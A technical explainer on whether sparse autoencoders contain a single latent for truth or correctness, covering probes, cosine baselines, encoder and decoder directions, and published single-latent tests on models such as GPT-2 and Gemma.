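# Whether sparse autoencoder dictionaries contain a clean truth or correctness latent

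## Truth probes, sparse autoencoders and what a clean truth latent would be

A large language model computes long lists of internal numbers as it predicts text, and researchers use two tools to study whether those numbers distinguish true statements from false ones. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, here statements marked true or false. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that breaks the same numbers into thousands or millions of components without using any labels. Probes for truth work well, at least on simple facts. Whether an SAE contains a single component that can replace the probe is a separate empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how one defines "truth" and what the component must do to count as a replacement.

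Truth probes and sparse autoencoders both work on a model's activations. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. An activation is the vector at one position after one layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations. Each position can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones, so the last token of a statement is the natural place to look for information about the whole statement.

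### How a truth probe is made

The recipe is short. A researcher collects statements, half of them true and half false, runs the model on each, and saves the activation at the last token after some chosen layer. The remaining step is to find a direction in activation space along which the two groups separate. Logistic regression does this by training. It scores a statement as

p(true) = σ(w · h)

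where h is the activation minus the average activation, w is a vector of weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w until the scores match the labels as well as they can, and w is then the truth direction. The alternative needs no training at all: average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract.

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

Logistic regression and the difference of means often classify about equally well but return different vectors. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why. Suppose the model stores truth along one direction and an unrelated property, such as topic, along another that is not quite perpendicular to it. Variation in topic then affects the truth score. Logistic regression adjusts its weight vector w to cancel this effect, which improves classification but leaves w pointing away from the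 direction where the model stores truth. The difference of means, θ, does not include this adjustment. Marks and Tegmark prove that for normally distributed activations with the same covariance Σ in both classes, logistic regression finds Σ⁻¹θ. This distinction matters when comparing a latent with "the" probe direction, since there are at least two candidates.

Marks and Tegmark's paper is the usual reference for truth probes, though others had trained such probes before. Critics had shown that earlier probes failed on sentences containing "not", which suggested that the probes had learned something that only correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark responded with deliberately simple datasets: "The city of [city] is in [country]", Spanish words with English translations, comparisons of numbers, and negated or combined versions of these. To find where in the sentence the relevant information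 sits, they gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ends by asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is TRUE or FALSE, then replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto. The answer shifted when they replaced activations over the city name, at the very end of the prompt, or over the statement's final word and the full stop after it. Their probes read an activation from one of those last two positions.

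Two simpler explanations for the probes' success are the wording of the statements and their plausibility, since true sentences tend to be likely ones. To test wording, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the words of the statements alone, with no access to a model, and found them close to chance on most of these datasets. After training on city statements and their negations, the word-based classifier scored 0.50 on negated Spanish translations, while the published probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the 13B and 70B models. To test plausibility, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text and tried them on the truth datasets. These probes did worse than chance where true statements tend to be the less likely ones, as with the negated statements. The truth probes therefore detect more than plausibility, although Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that uncontroversial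 statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

A truth probe can score well on simple facts and poorly on statements that take a few steps to verify. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a logistic probe at every layer of four models and scored each by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is guessing). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for single facts about cities, negated facts and pairs of facts scored close to 1 by the early or middle layers. On statements that required counting how many of five listed cities lie in a given country, a probe trained on that same task reached 0.82, and one trained on the two-city version reached 0.57.

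AUROC also somewhat overstates how well a probe works. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one truth direction on Qwen3-32B, froze it, and applied it to 200 new statements in each of 15 models, with a median AUROC of 0.96. At a threshold that passed only 1 percent of the false statements, the direction caught a median of half the true ones.

Probes do not have to be linear, but for simple statements a single weighted sum seems to capture all of the available signal. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks on three models and four datasets. The linear probes reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000, and the networks never beat them by more than 0.010. The test sets were small, with at most 400 items per dataset and a fifth of those held out, but *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also reports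 that neural-network probes did worse than linear ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns to take an activation apart and put it back together. Its units are called latents, and there are many more of them than there are numbers in the activation. For an activation x, the encoder computes how strongly each latent fires, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the result:

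f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Each row of W is one latent's encoder direction, which determines when that latent fires. Each column dᵢ of D is latent i's decoder direction, which is multiplied by the latent's strength fᵢ and added to the reconstruction x̂. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The dictionary is the full set of decoder directions.

Reconstruction alone would be a poor goal, since a network with so many units could copy its input in countless uninformative ways. Training therefore also demands sparsity, meaning that only a few latents may fire on any one token. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the quantity that training minimises has the form

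‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where the left-hand term is the reconstruction error, S penalises codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Researchers have enforced sparsity in three main ways:

- **L1.** The penalty is the sum of the latents' strengths. It is easy to train, but it charges for strength as well as for firing, and so pushes every latent to fire more weakly than an accurate reconstruction requires.
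- **TopK.** The encoder keeps the k strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used this method, which needs no penalty term, to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4.
- **JumpReLU.** Each latent has its own learned threshold. Below it the latent is silent; above it the value passes through unchanged. The penalty counts the active latents (their average number per token is the L0) and ignores their strength. A count gives no gradient for training the thresholds, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues substitute an approximate one near each threshold.

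Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels on activations from ordinary text, and people work out what a latent means afterwards by looking at what makes it fire. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The latents included ones for the Golden Gate Bridge and for discussions of neuroscience.

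In all three versions, a latent's strength is zero or positive, whereas a truth probe's score is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. Suppose an activation contains +1 unit of a truth direction t on true statements, −1 unit on false ones, and none on the great majority of tokens, where no claim has just ended. A latent with decoder direction t can reconstruct this component on true statements, but false statements need a second latent that points along −t. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that conventional dictionaries split two-sided concepts, such as male and female, in this way. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that this uses two latents for every such axis. Both papers propose designs that allow negative values, but the most widely used dictionaries do not allow them.

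Even with this restriction, a latent that fires on every true statement and no false one ranks all the true statements above the false ones. But it can't distinguish a false statement from a token where truth is not at issue, and switching it off would remove the sign of truth without adding any sign of falsehood. A fair search therefore looks for a "false" latent as well as a "true" one.

### Why people expected a truth latent

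The expectation that a sparse autoencoder will contain a truth latent rests on two hypotheses that Templeton and colleagues give as the motivation for their own work. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. If both hold, an activation is a sum of concept directions, most of them absent on any given token, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes the purpose of a sparse autoencoder as recovering those directions. Truth probes seem to show that truth has a direction, so one of the dictionary's latents ought to represent it.

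There is also some reason to think that models would learn such a direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. Distinguishing the two kinds of text helps such a model predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and then, more slowly, learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly. Ravfogel and colleagues report evidence of the same pattern in pretrained language models, though they present it as one possible way among others that such a direction could form.

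Sparse autoencoders are attractive in practice because they are trained without labels. A difference of means requires labelled examples and yields one vector, for the concept that was labelled. Labels are easy to get for statements about cities and countries, but not for claims that nobody can check or for what a model itself takes to be true. A dictionary provides all its latents at once, and a researcher who recognised the truth latent among them could in principle use it where labels do not exist. Results from Gao and colleagues are somewhat encouraging. They tested how well the best single latent did on each of 61 classification tasks, for concepts such as sentiment that a good dictionary might be expected to contain. The scores improved as training went on, even though the training used no labels.

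However, the training loss does not reward representing truth, which weakens the argument. Training favors latents that reduce reconstruction error on ordinary text, and a direction that separates true from false statements in a curated list about cities may account for very little of the variation there. Training could then leave it out, or spread it over several latents, with almost no increase in the loss. Researchers also cannot check the learned latents against the true features of a real language model, because those are unknown, which is why *Sparse but Wrong* works with toy models. Results for another concept, harmful intent, are a further reason for caution. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested sparse autoencoders on detecting it in prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, and partly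 for that reason the team gave fundamental work on them a lower priority.

### Four targets that go by the name of truth

Much confusion in this literature comes from running together four properties, each of which a latent could track without tracking the others.

A statement's truth is a property of the text the model reads. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false regardless of who wrote it or what the model says next. Marks and Tegmark study this property and explicitly set the others aside.

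Correctness is a property of the model's own answer. A model asked for the capital of Australia is correct if it replies "Canberra" and incorrect if it replies "Sydney". *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computes a direction for correctness as a difference of means over fifty labelled examples. Truth and correctness are easy to confuse because researchers can study both with the same questions. Aiersilan's probes, for instance, measure the truth of a given text, because the benchmark supplied the answers and the model only read them. Yet they are presented as detectors of hallucination, which is a fault in what a model writes.

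Whether the model knows about a subject is another separate property. A model may have plenty of information about a famous footballer and none about an amateur of the same name, before it says anything true or false about either. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) isolates this property by comparing the same denial after a question the model can answer and after an unknowable one. The resulting "knowledge direction" reached AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.87 on two sets of deception tests. Knowledge is evidently relevant to lying, since a model can only conceal what it knows, but knowing something is not the same as lying about it.

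Honesty concerns the relation between what a model says and what it has reason to think. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to give the wrong verdict on factual statements. The model still gave the correct verdict 40 percent of the time, so even in this simple case, a label that records the instruction does not reliably record what the model did. Templeton and colleagues, who found latents related to lying and deception, similarly warn that knowing about lies differs from telling them.

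The table below shows how the four come apart when a model reads a statement and answers "True" or "False".

| Situation | Statement | Model's answer | Knows the subject? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads "Paris is in Egypt" and answers "False" | False | Correct | Yes | Yes |
| Reads "Paris is in Egypt", has instructions to lie, answers "True" | False | Incorrect | Yes | No |
| Reads a true claim about an obscure village and guesses "True" | True | Correct | No | Unclear |
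| Reads a true claim about a famous person, shares a common misconception, answers "False" | True | Incorrect | Yes | Yes |

A dataset that contains only situations like the one in the top row cannot show which of the four a latent represents. For example, a latent for familiar subjects could look like a correctness latent on any set of questions that the model answers correctly when the subject is familiar and incorrectly when it isn't.

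### Four tests of a clean latent

A "clean" latent for truth, or for any of the other targets, would do alone what a probe does with the whole activation. This claim can be split into four tests.

**Classification.** The latent should separate true from false about as well as a probe. The standard test is the k-sparse probe, a classifier that can use only k latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains that high accuracy at small k means a concept sits in few latents, so a clean latent should succeed at k = 1. Among thousands of latents, some will fit any small dataset by luck, so the latent must be chosen on one set of data and tested on another. The result can also depend on whether the probe reads the latent's strength or its raw value before negative numbers are set to zero. Gao and colleagues used the raw value, which is more lenient for a two-sided concept like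 truth because it keeps the negative side.

**Alignment.** The latent's direction should be close to the probe's, usually as measured by cosine similarity. A latent has an encoder direction and a decoder direction, and each corresponds to a different kind of probe. The encoder direction is used to read the activation, like the weights of a logistic regression probe, and may tilt away from the concept's vector to avoid interference from other features. The decoder direction is supposed to be the concept's vector itself, so its natural counterpart is the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements.

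**Generality.** The latent should work across topics and phrasings, including negated sentences, where some probes fail. A latent that fires only on correct statements about capital cities would be too narrow. Probes have set a high standard for generality. In the two larger models that Marks and Tegmark studied, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95 percent accurate on statements about Spanish translations.

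**Intervention.** Changing the latent should change the model's answers. An experimenter can subtract the latent's contribution fᵢdᵢ from the residual stream, or add more of it, and let the model continue. If the latent encodes whether the model classifies a statement as true, the model should now classify as false a statement it would have classified as true, without changes to its other behaviour.

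A direction that passes one test for a truth latent may still fail the others. Marks and Tegmark pushed the activations of false statements along each of their probes' directions and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model calls false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. On LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on city statements, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two classified the test statements about equally well. The direction separating likely from unlikely text scored 0.70, despite being an unreliable guide to truth. Tiwari and colleagues report a similar mismatch among latents. Of the 16 closest to a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, only two were also among the 16 to which the model's True or False answer was most sensitive.

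## How the match between a latent and a truth direction is measured

The simplest way to compare a latent with a truth probe is to take the cosine between their directions. If even the best latent in a dictionary has a low cosine with the probe, this can mean that the dictionary missed the truth direction, that the latent is perfect but the probe points in a slightly different direction, or that the researcher compared the probe with the wrong one of the latent's two vectors (encoder and decoder).

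### What a cosine means

For a latent's decoder direction d and a probe direction w, the cosine is

cos(d, w) = (d · w) / (‖d‖ ‖w‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the latent's vector and the truth direction point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. A latent that points away from truth could be the "false" latent of a pair, so the absolute value is usually what matters.

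The squared cosine is easier to interpret than the cosine because it gives the share of the probe vector's squared length that lies along the latent's direction. A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to 4 percent, 0.5 to 25 percent, and 0.71 to about half. It would take 25 mutually perpendicular latents, each with a cosine of 0.2, to rebuild the whole probe vector.

The decoder cosine is popular partly because it takes little compute. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes that it needs only the autoencoder's weights, with no activations or experiments on the model. A higher cosine is only loosely associated with similarity in meaning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared 95,206 pairs of latents from 136 autoencoders and found that pairs with higher decoder cosines tended to have more similar written explanations, but the median rank correlation between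 cosine and explanation similarity within a single autoencoder was only about 0.43.

### The chance level

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. In d dimensions their cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For a model such as Gemma-2-9B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers, the standard deviation is 0.017. A search through a dictionary picks the best of many candidates, though, and so does better than a single random draw. Among m random directions, the largest absolute cosine with a fixed vector is roughly

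√(2 ln(2m) / d)

For 16,384 latents in 3,584 dimensions this gives 0.08, which is slightly too high because the formula is approximate. Dictionary size has little effect because the formula uses the logarithm of m. A million latents would raise the figure only to 0.09. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the limiting distributions of these extreme angles.

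A best cosine of 0.2 is far above chance by this standard, but the formula assumes that all directions are equally likely, and real activations vary much more along some directions than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's activations on the paper's true and false statements effectively occupy fewer than 100 of their 8,192 dimensions. If a probe and 16,384 random latents all lay within the same 100 dimensions, the best cosine would be around 0.4 by chance. Dictionaries are trained on text far more varied than lists of short statements, so the right baseline for them is probably between 0.08 and 0.4.

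Measuring the baseline is safer than calculating it. A researcher can shuffle the true and false labels, compute a new direction from the shuffled data, and record the highest cosine between that direction and any latent. Repeating this many times shows how high the best cosine gets by chance.

Classification scores need similar controls. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied individual activations from a model's written-out reasoning into runs in which the model had to answer immediately, then trained probes to predict which copies would lead to the correct answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.84. Probes trained on arbitrary labels, one for each position in the reasoning, still reached 0.62, because activations contain information about their position in the text. The real probes clearly detected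 something more, but their score should be compared with 0.62 rather than the chance level of 0.5.

### Why a perfect truth latent can score below 1

As the previous section explained, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel variation that has nothing to do with truth. A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose activations have only two dimensions. The model adds t = (1, 0) for a true statement and −t for a false one. It also adds some amount s of a topic direction n = (1, 1)/√2, where s varies widely and is unrelated to truth. The activation is then

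h = ±t + s n

The best probe direction, w = (1, −1)/√2, is perpendicular to n, so the topic does not affect its score. The table compares this direction with reading the activation along t itself.

| Statement | s | Activation | Score along t | Score along w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | (3.12, 2.12) | 3.12 | 0.71 |
| False | 5 | (2.54, 3.54) | 2.54 | −0.71 |
| True | −2 | (−0.41, −1.41) | −0.41 | 0.71 |

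Projecting the three statements onto t ranks the false one above one of the true ones, even though t is exactly the direction in which the model stores truth. The false statement is correctly separated from both true ones when they are projected onto w instead. The cosine between t and w is 0.71, so a dictionary with t as a decoder direction would appear to capture only half of the best probe.

The same result follows from the formula that Marks and Tegmark prove for logistic regression, in which the probe direction is Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the covariance and θ is the difference of means. Here θ points along t, because the topic averages out within each class. Since Σ is very large along n, multiplying by its inverse nearly removes the part of θ that lies along n, and what remains points along w.

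A real model has thousands of dimensions and many sources of irrelevant variation, but the overlaps add up. If the nuisance directions are perpendicular to one another and each has a large variance, then

cos²(w, t) = 1 − (c₁² + c₂² + …)

where cᵢ is the cosine between truth and the i-th nuisance direction. Fifty nuisance directions with cosines of just 0.1 are enough to bring the match down to 0.71 again. The almost perpendicular directions of the superposition hypothesis would produce many small overlaps of this kind.

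Mehrafarin and Konstas measured how far logistic regression probes tilt away from the difference of means, using 150 probes from 25 reasoning tasks, two models and three layers of each. They compared each probe's weights with a vector almost identical to the difference of means (median cosine 0.99). The median cosine between the weights and this vector was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Their labels recorded whether a copied activation led to the right answer, not whether a statement was true, so the figures for truth probes could differ. But if truth probes tilt as much, a latent that matched the difference of means perfectly would have a cosine of only about 0.2 or 0.3 with them, and a researcher could easily conclude that it didn't match.

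There is a way to undo the tilt. Haufe and colleagues worked it out for brain imaging, where researchers wanted to know which brain signals a classifier was picking up, and *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it in that field. Multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance of the data gives a vector known as the activation pattern:

a = Σw

In the two-dimensional example, this recovers t exactly when Σ is computed over all the statements together. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared this pattern with their probes' weights. Anyone with a published probe and a sample of activations can make the same correction before comparing the probe with decoder directions.

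The difference of means is a better target for a decoder direction, and unlike logistic regression weights, it doesn't depend on how strongly training penalises large weights. However, it includes everything that differs on average between the two classes. If most of the statements ending in "China" were true, the difference of means would contain some of the model's direction for China, and a pure truth latent would again fall short of 1. Marks and Tegmark guarded against this by making each country appear as often in the false statements as in the true ones. They also trained some probes on statements together with their negations, so that the close association between a city and its country would occur in both true plain statements and false negated ones.

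Every kind of probe has its own bias, so it helps to compare the probes with each other before comparing them with a latent. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of deception probe trained on the same data. The agreement between two probes limits how well any latent can match both. If the cosine between the probes is 0.3, no vector can have a cosine above 0.81 with both.

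### Encoder and decoder directions

Of a latent's two directions, only the encoder direction should share the probe's tilt. In the two-dimensional example, the ideal truth latent has an encoder direction along w and a decoder direction along t, which leads to these cosines:

| | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Encoder direction | 0.71 | 1.00 |

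A researcher who compares the decoder direction with a logistic regression probe would report 0.71 for a latent with nothing wrong with it.

The match between encoder and logistic regression is less exact in practice. The encoder is trained on ordinary text, where the irrelevant variation differs from that in a set of statements about cities, so it may tilt in a different direction. Whether a latent fires also depends on its offset and threshold as well as the encoder's weights, and in a TopK autoencoder, on how strongly the other latents respond.

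### Weighting the cosine by the data

An ordinary cosine treats all dimensions as equally important. If activations hardly vary along most of them, two probes can have very different weights there and still give every statement nearly the same score. Ying and colleagues deal with this by using a covariance-weighted cosine, also called the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

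Here u and v are the two sets of weights and Σ is the covariance of the test data. The formula gives the correlation between the two scores, u · h and v · h, across that data. Dimensions in which the data barely vary contribute almost nothing. Ying and colleagues found that this correlation is a far better predictor than the ordinary cosine of how well a truth probe transfers from one dataset to another.

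To apply this to a latent, a researcher uses its encoder direction as u and the probe's weights as v. The result is the correlation between the probe's score and the latent's value before the encoder sets negative numbers to zero. This correlation depends on the data used to compute Σ, so a high value on statements about cities is weak evidence of a high one on arithmetic. The two scores can also correlate because both vary with the topic rather than with truth.

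The covariance-weighted cosine should not be applied to decoder directions, because they write to the activation rather than read from it. In the two-dimensional example, if the topic amount s has a variance of 16, the covariance-weighted cosine between t and w is only 0.33, less than half the ordinary cosine. This shows that a score along t mostly measures topic, but it does not mean that t is a poor decoder direction for truth.

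### When the latent fires

A decoder cosine does not show which statements make a latent fire. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that decoder cosine and firing pattern can be completely independent, even in an autoencoder that reconstructs activations perfectly. Two latents can have the same decoder direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular decoder directions and always fire together with proportional activations.

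A latent's decoder direction could have a cosine of 1 with the difference of means even if the latent fires only on statements about geography. Another latent could fire on every true statement in a dataset but have a decoder direction with a low cosine with the difference of means, because it represents something that happens to accompany truth in that dataset. To rule out these cases, a researcher has to run the model on labelled statements and record each latent's activations.

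One simple statistic is a latent's average activation on true statements minus its average on false ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses the size of this difference to choose k latents and then trains a linear probe on them. The method is quick, but it favours latents that fire strongly over those that fire reliably. For example, suppose two latents never fire on false statements. One that fires with strength 40 on a tenth of the true statements scores 4, while one that fires with strength 1 on every true statement scores 1, even though only the second separates true from false perfectly.

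| Latent | Difference in averages | Correlation with the label | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but rare | 4 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Weak but reliable | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The difference in averages ranks the nearly useless latent first, while correlation and AUROC both rank the perfect one first. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but correlation falls if a latent's strength varies a lot among the true statements.

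A 1-sparse probe is the most direct test of whether a single latent can replace a full probe, but its result depends heavily on the encoder. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In some of them, the encoder scored latents by their cosine with the activation, so that the activation's length mattered less. Reconstruction quality was practically the same as with a standard encoder, but average performance on eight single-latent tests rose from 0.667 to about 0.81. A poor 1-sparse result can therefore come from the encoder, even if the decoder directions are good. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), which looks for latents that detect whether a question is answerable, reports single-latent accuracy both before and after the encoder sets negative values to zero, which shows how much accuracy is lost in that step.

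The same paper also measures cosines between a linear probe and groups of latents, and finds that larger groups are closer to the probe. It treats this as weak evidence that the probe combines several more general latents. The evidence is weak because some of the increase would occur even with random directions. If a researcher picks the 100 best matches from 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions and adds them together with the right signs, the sum has a cosine of about 0.45 with the target, while the single best match has a cosine below 0.08. Any claim about a group of latents therefore needs a baseline for groups of the same size, selected in the same way.

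Suvorikova and colleagues define a separate causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when each of two latents is removed. Directions and firing patterns do not show this effect. Under the simplifying assumption that the rest of the model acts as a fixed linear map, causal similarity cannot exceed the degree to which the latents fire together. But latents with perpendicular decoder directions can have identical effects on the output if later layers turn both directions into the same change.

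### Why a truth direction should not go through the encoder

It can be badly misleading to feed a truth direction to the sparse autoencoder as if it were an activation and see which latents fire. Researchers can do this because the two have the same number of coordinates, and it avoids all these comparisons. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show the problem in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, using a steering vector, which is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Theirs was a difference of means for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, which they computed from 340 pairs of prompts in the small model Gemma 2 2B.

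The first problem was that the corrigibility steering vector was much shorter than a typical activation, so most of its apparent interpretation came from the encoder's learned offsets. Mayne and colleagues checked this by also encoding a vector of zeros, which gave almost the same result. Four of the five most active latents were identical, and the strongest fired at 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zeros.

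Making the vector longer does not fix this, because scaling cannot restore the constant components removed by subtracting one average activation from another. These components are present in activations whatever the text says, and the encoder's offsets are there to cancel them. For the strongest latent, the activations of random prompts were on average highly negative along its direction, and an offset of 86.20 brought its typical value back to about zero.

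The second problem is that a difference between two averages can have negative components. Of the latents that fired on either kind of prompt, 51.2 percent fired more strongly on the prompts without the target behaviour. These latents should count negatively in the steering vector, but the encoder gives them a value of zero. The encoder can also produce false positives. One latent fired strongly on those prompts, and its direction had a cosine of −0.82 with that of a second latent, which rarely fired on either kind. The steering vector pointed away from the first latent's direction and therefore towards the second's, which made the second latent appear important.

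The same errors can affect a truth direction. Taking the difference of means between true and false statements also cancels the components that are constant across them, and any latents that fire on false statements contribute negatively to the result. Logistic regression weights are an even stranger input, since they are used to score activations and are not a difference between them.

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the real activations first and subtracting afterwards. For truth, this means running every true and false statement through the autoencoder and taking the difference between each latent's average on the true statements and its average on the false ones, which can be negative. The autoencoder receives only normal inputs this way, but errors in encoding the two sets of statements can add up. A researcher can also multiply the difference of means by the encoder's weights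 alone, leaving out the offsets and the step that removes negative values. This gives the exact difference in each latent's average raw value, but almost every latent will have a nonzero value. Other methods skip the encoder and build the vector as a sparse sum of decoder directions. They avoid the problem with the offsets, but Mayne and colleagues note that latents with opposite directions still leave more than one way to write the same vector.

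### Which measure answers which question

Disagreements between the measures can help explain why a latent and a truth direction don't match. A latent that has a high decoder cosine but classifies poorly may fire on only some kinds of true statement. A latent that classifies well despite a low cosine with the difference of means may represent something that accompanies truth in that dataset, and testing it on new topics would help check this. If the cosine is high with the difference of means but low with logistic regression, the likely explanation is the tilt of the logistic regression probe.

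| Question | Suitable measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Does the dictionary contain the direction along which true and false activations differ? | Cosine between decoder directions and the difference of means | The best cosine after shuffling the labels |
| Does a latent read activations the way a probe does? | Covariance-weighted cosine between the encoder direction and the probe's weights | The same measure for probes of unrelated properties |
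| Can one latent tell true statements from false ones? | AUROC or accuracy of a 1-sparse probe on new statements | A probe that uses the whole activation |
| Which latents make up the difference between true and false statements? | Difference in each latent's average activation, divided by its usual variation | The same difference after shuffling the labels |
| Do several latents together contain the probe's direction? | Share of the direction's squared length that they can rebuild | Equally large groups chosen to match a random direction |
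| Does the model use the latent when it answers? | Change in the answer after changing the latent | Equally large changes to other latents |

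## Tests of single and combined latents for truth, correctness and answerability

Several groups have searched sparse autoencoders for latents that could replace a probe. The best single latent usually captured part of the probe's signal, and about a hundred latents together often captured nearly all of it. Results on new kinds of text were much less consistent. Some tests concern whether an answer is true, while others concern whether a passage answers a question or whether a response sticks to its sources, so a result for one target is only indirect evidence about another.

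### How much of the signal one latent carries

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, searched for a correctness latent in GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. The model read a question with one of its answers, and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token. They call their target correctness, but the model did not write the answers, so the test concerns whether a given text is true.

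Cho and colleagues computed the correlation between each of the 24,576 latents in the layer 6 dictionary and the correct or incorrect label. To rule out chance correlations, they counted only those with a p-value below 0.000002. Only 307 latents passed, and the strongest correlation was 0.238 in absolute value. That latent accounts for less than 6 percent of the variance in the labels, which is the square of its correlation. They report more than 35 percent for linear probes.

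That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because layer 6 is not where GPT-2 small's signal is strongest. In a layer-by-layer comparison, a probe's AUROC was 0.70 halfway through the model and 0.77 at the end. These scores can be roughly converted into shares of variance. If the two classes are equally large and their scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

r² = d² / (d² + 4)

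AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table fills in the missing figures with these formulas.

| | Share of variance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best latent, layer 6 | 0.06 | 0.64 (converted) |
| Probe, halfway through the model | 0.13 (converted) | 0.70 |
| Probe, end of the model | 0.22 (converted) | 0.77 |
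| Figure given for linear probes | 0.35 | 0.85 (converted) |

The conversion is only approximate for the best latent, because a latent's strength is often zero and never negative. Even so, comparing 0.64 with 0.70 seems fairest. The 35 percent figure corresponds to a higher AUROC than any Cho and colleagues report for GPT-2 small, so it may describe a larger model or a probe's fit to its own training data. However, 0.238 is the highest of 24,576 correlations, so it would probably be lower on new questions.

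The dictionary also may not have worked properly on this data. Cho and colleagues report that 21,857 latents were active between 1 and 10 percent of the time, and 2,706 more than 10 percent. If these are frequencies per token, at least 489 latents were active per token on average. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet averaged fewer than 300, although they were at least 40 times larger. An autoencoder can activate too many latents when its input is scaled or centred differently from its training data, which would make all its latents less informative. The appendix that describes the test gives no reconstruction error, which would help show whether the dictionary worked properly.

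The latents that correlated with the labels appear to track how an answer is worded rather than whether it is true. Those associated with incorrect answers activated on hedging, markers of uncertainty and abstract concepts, while those associated with correct answers activated on names, numbers and specific facts. These latents would predict truth only in a dataset where correct answers happen to be more specific.

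The GPT-2 result is therefore weak evidence about larger models. Cho and colleagues found that probes reached AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.97 in the eight models they tested that had at least a billion parameters. A search for a truth latent would be more informative in a model where the signal is that strong.

Single latents did better on answerability, meaning whether a model has what it needs to answer a question. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports tests on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents at layers 20 and 31. The main dataset was SQuAD, which pairs each short passage with questions it may or may not answer. The search for latents used 2,000 examples, half of them answerable, and the test set contained another 1,800.

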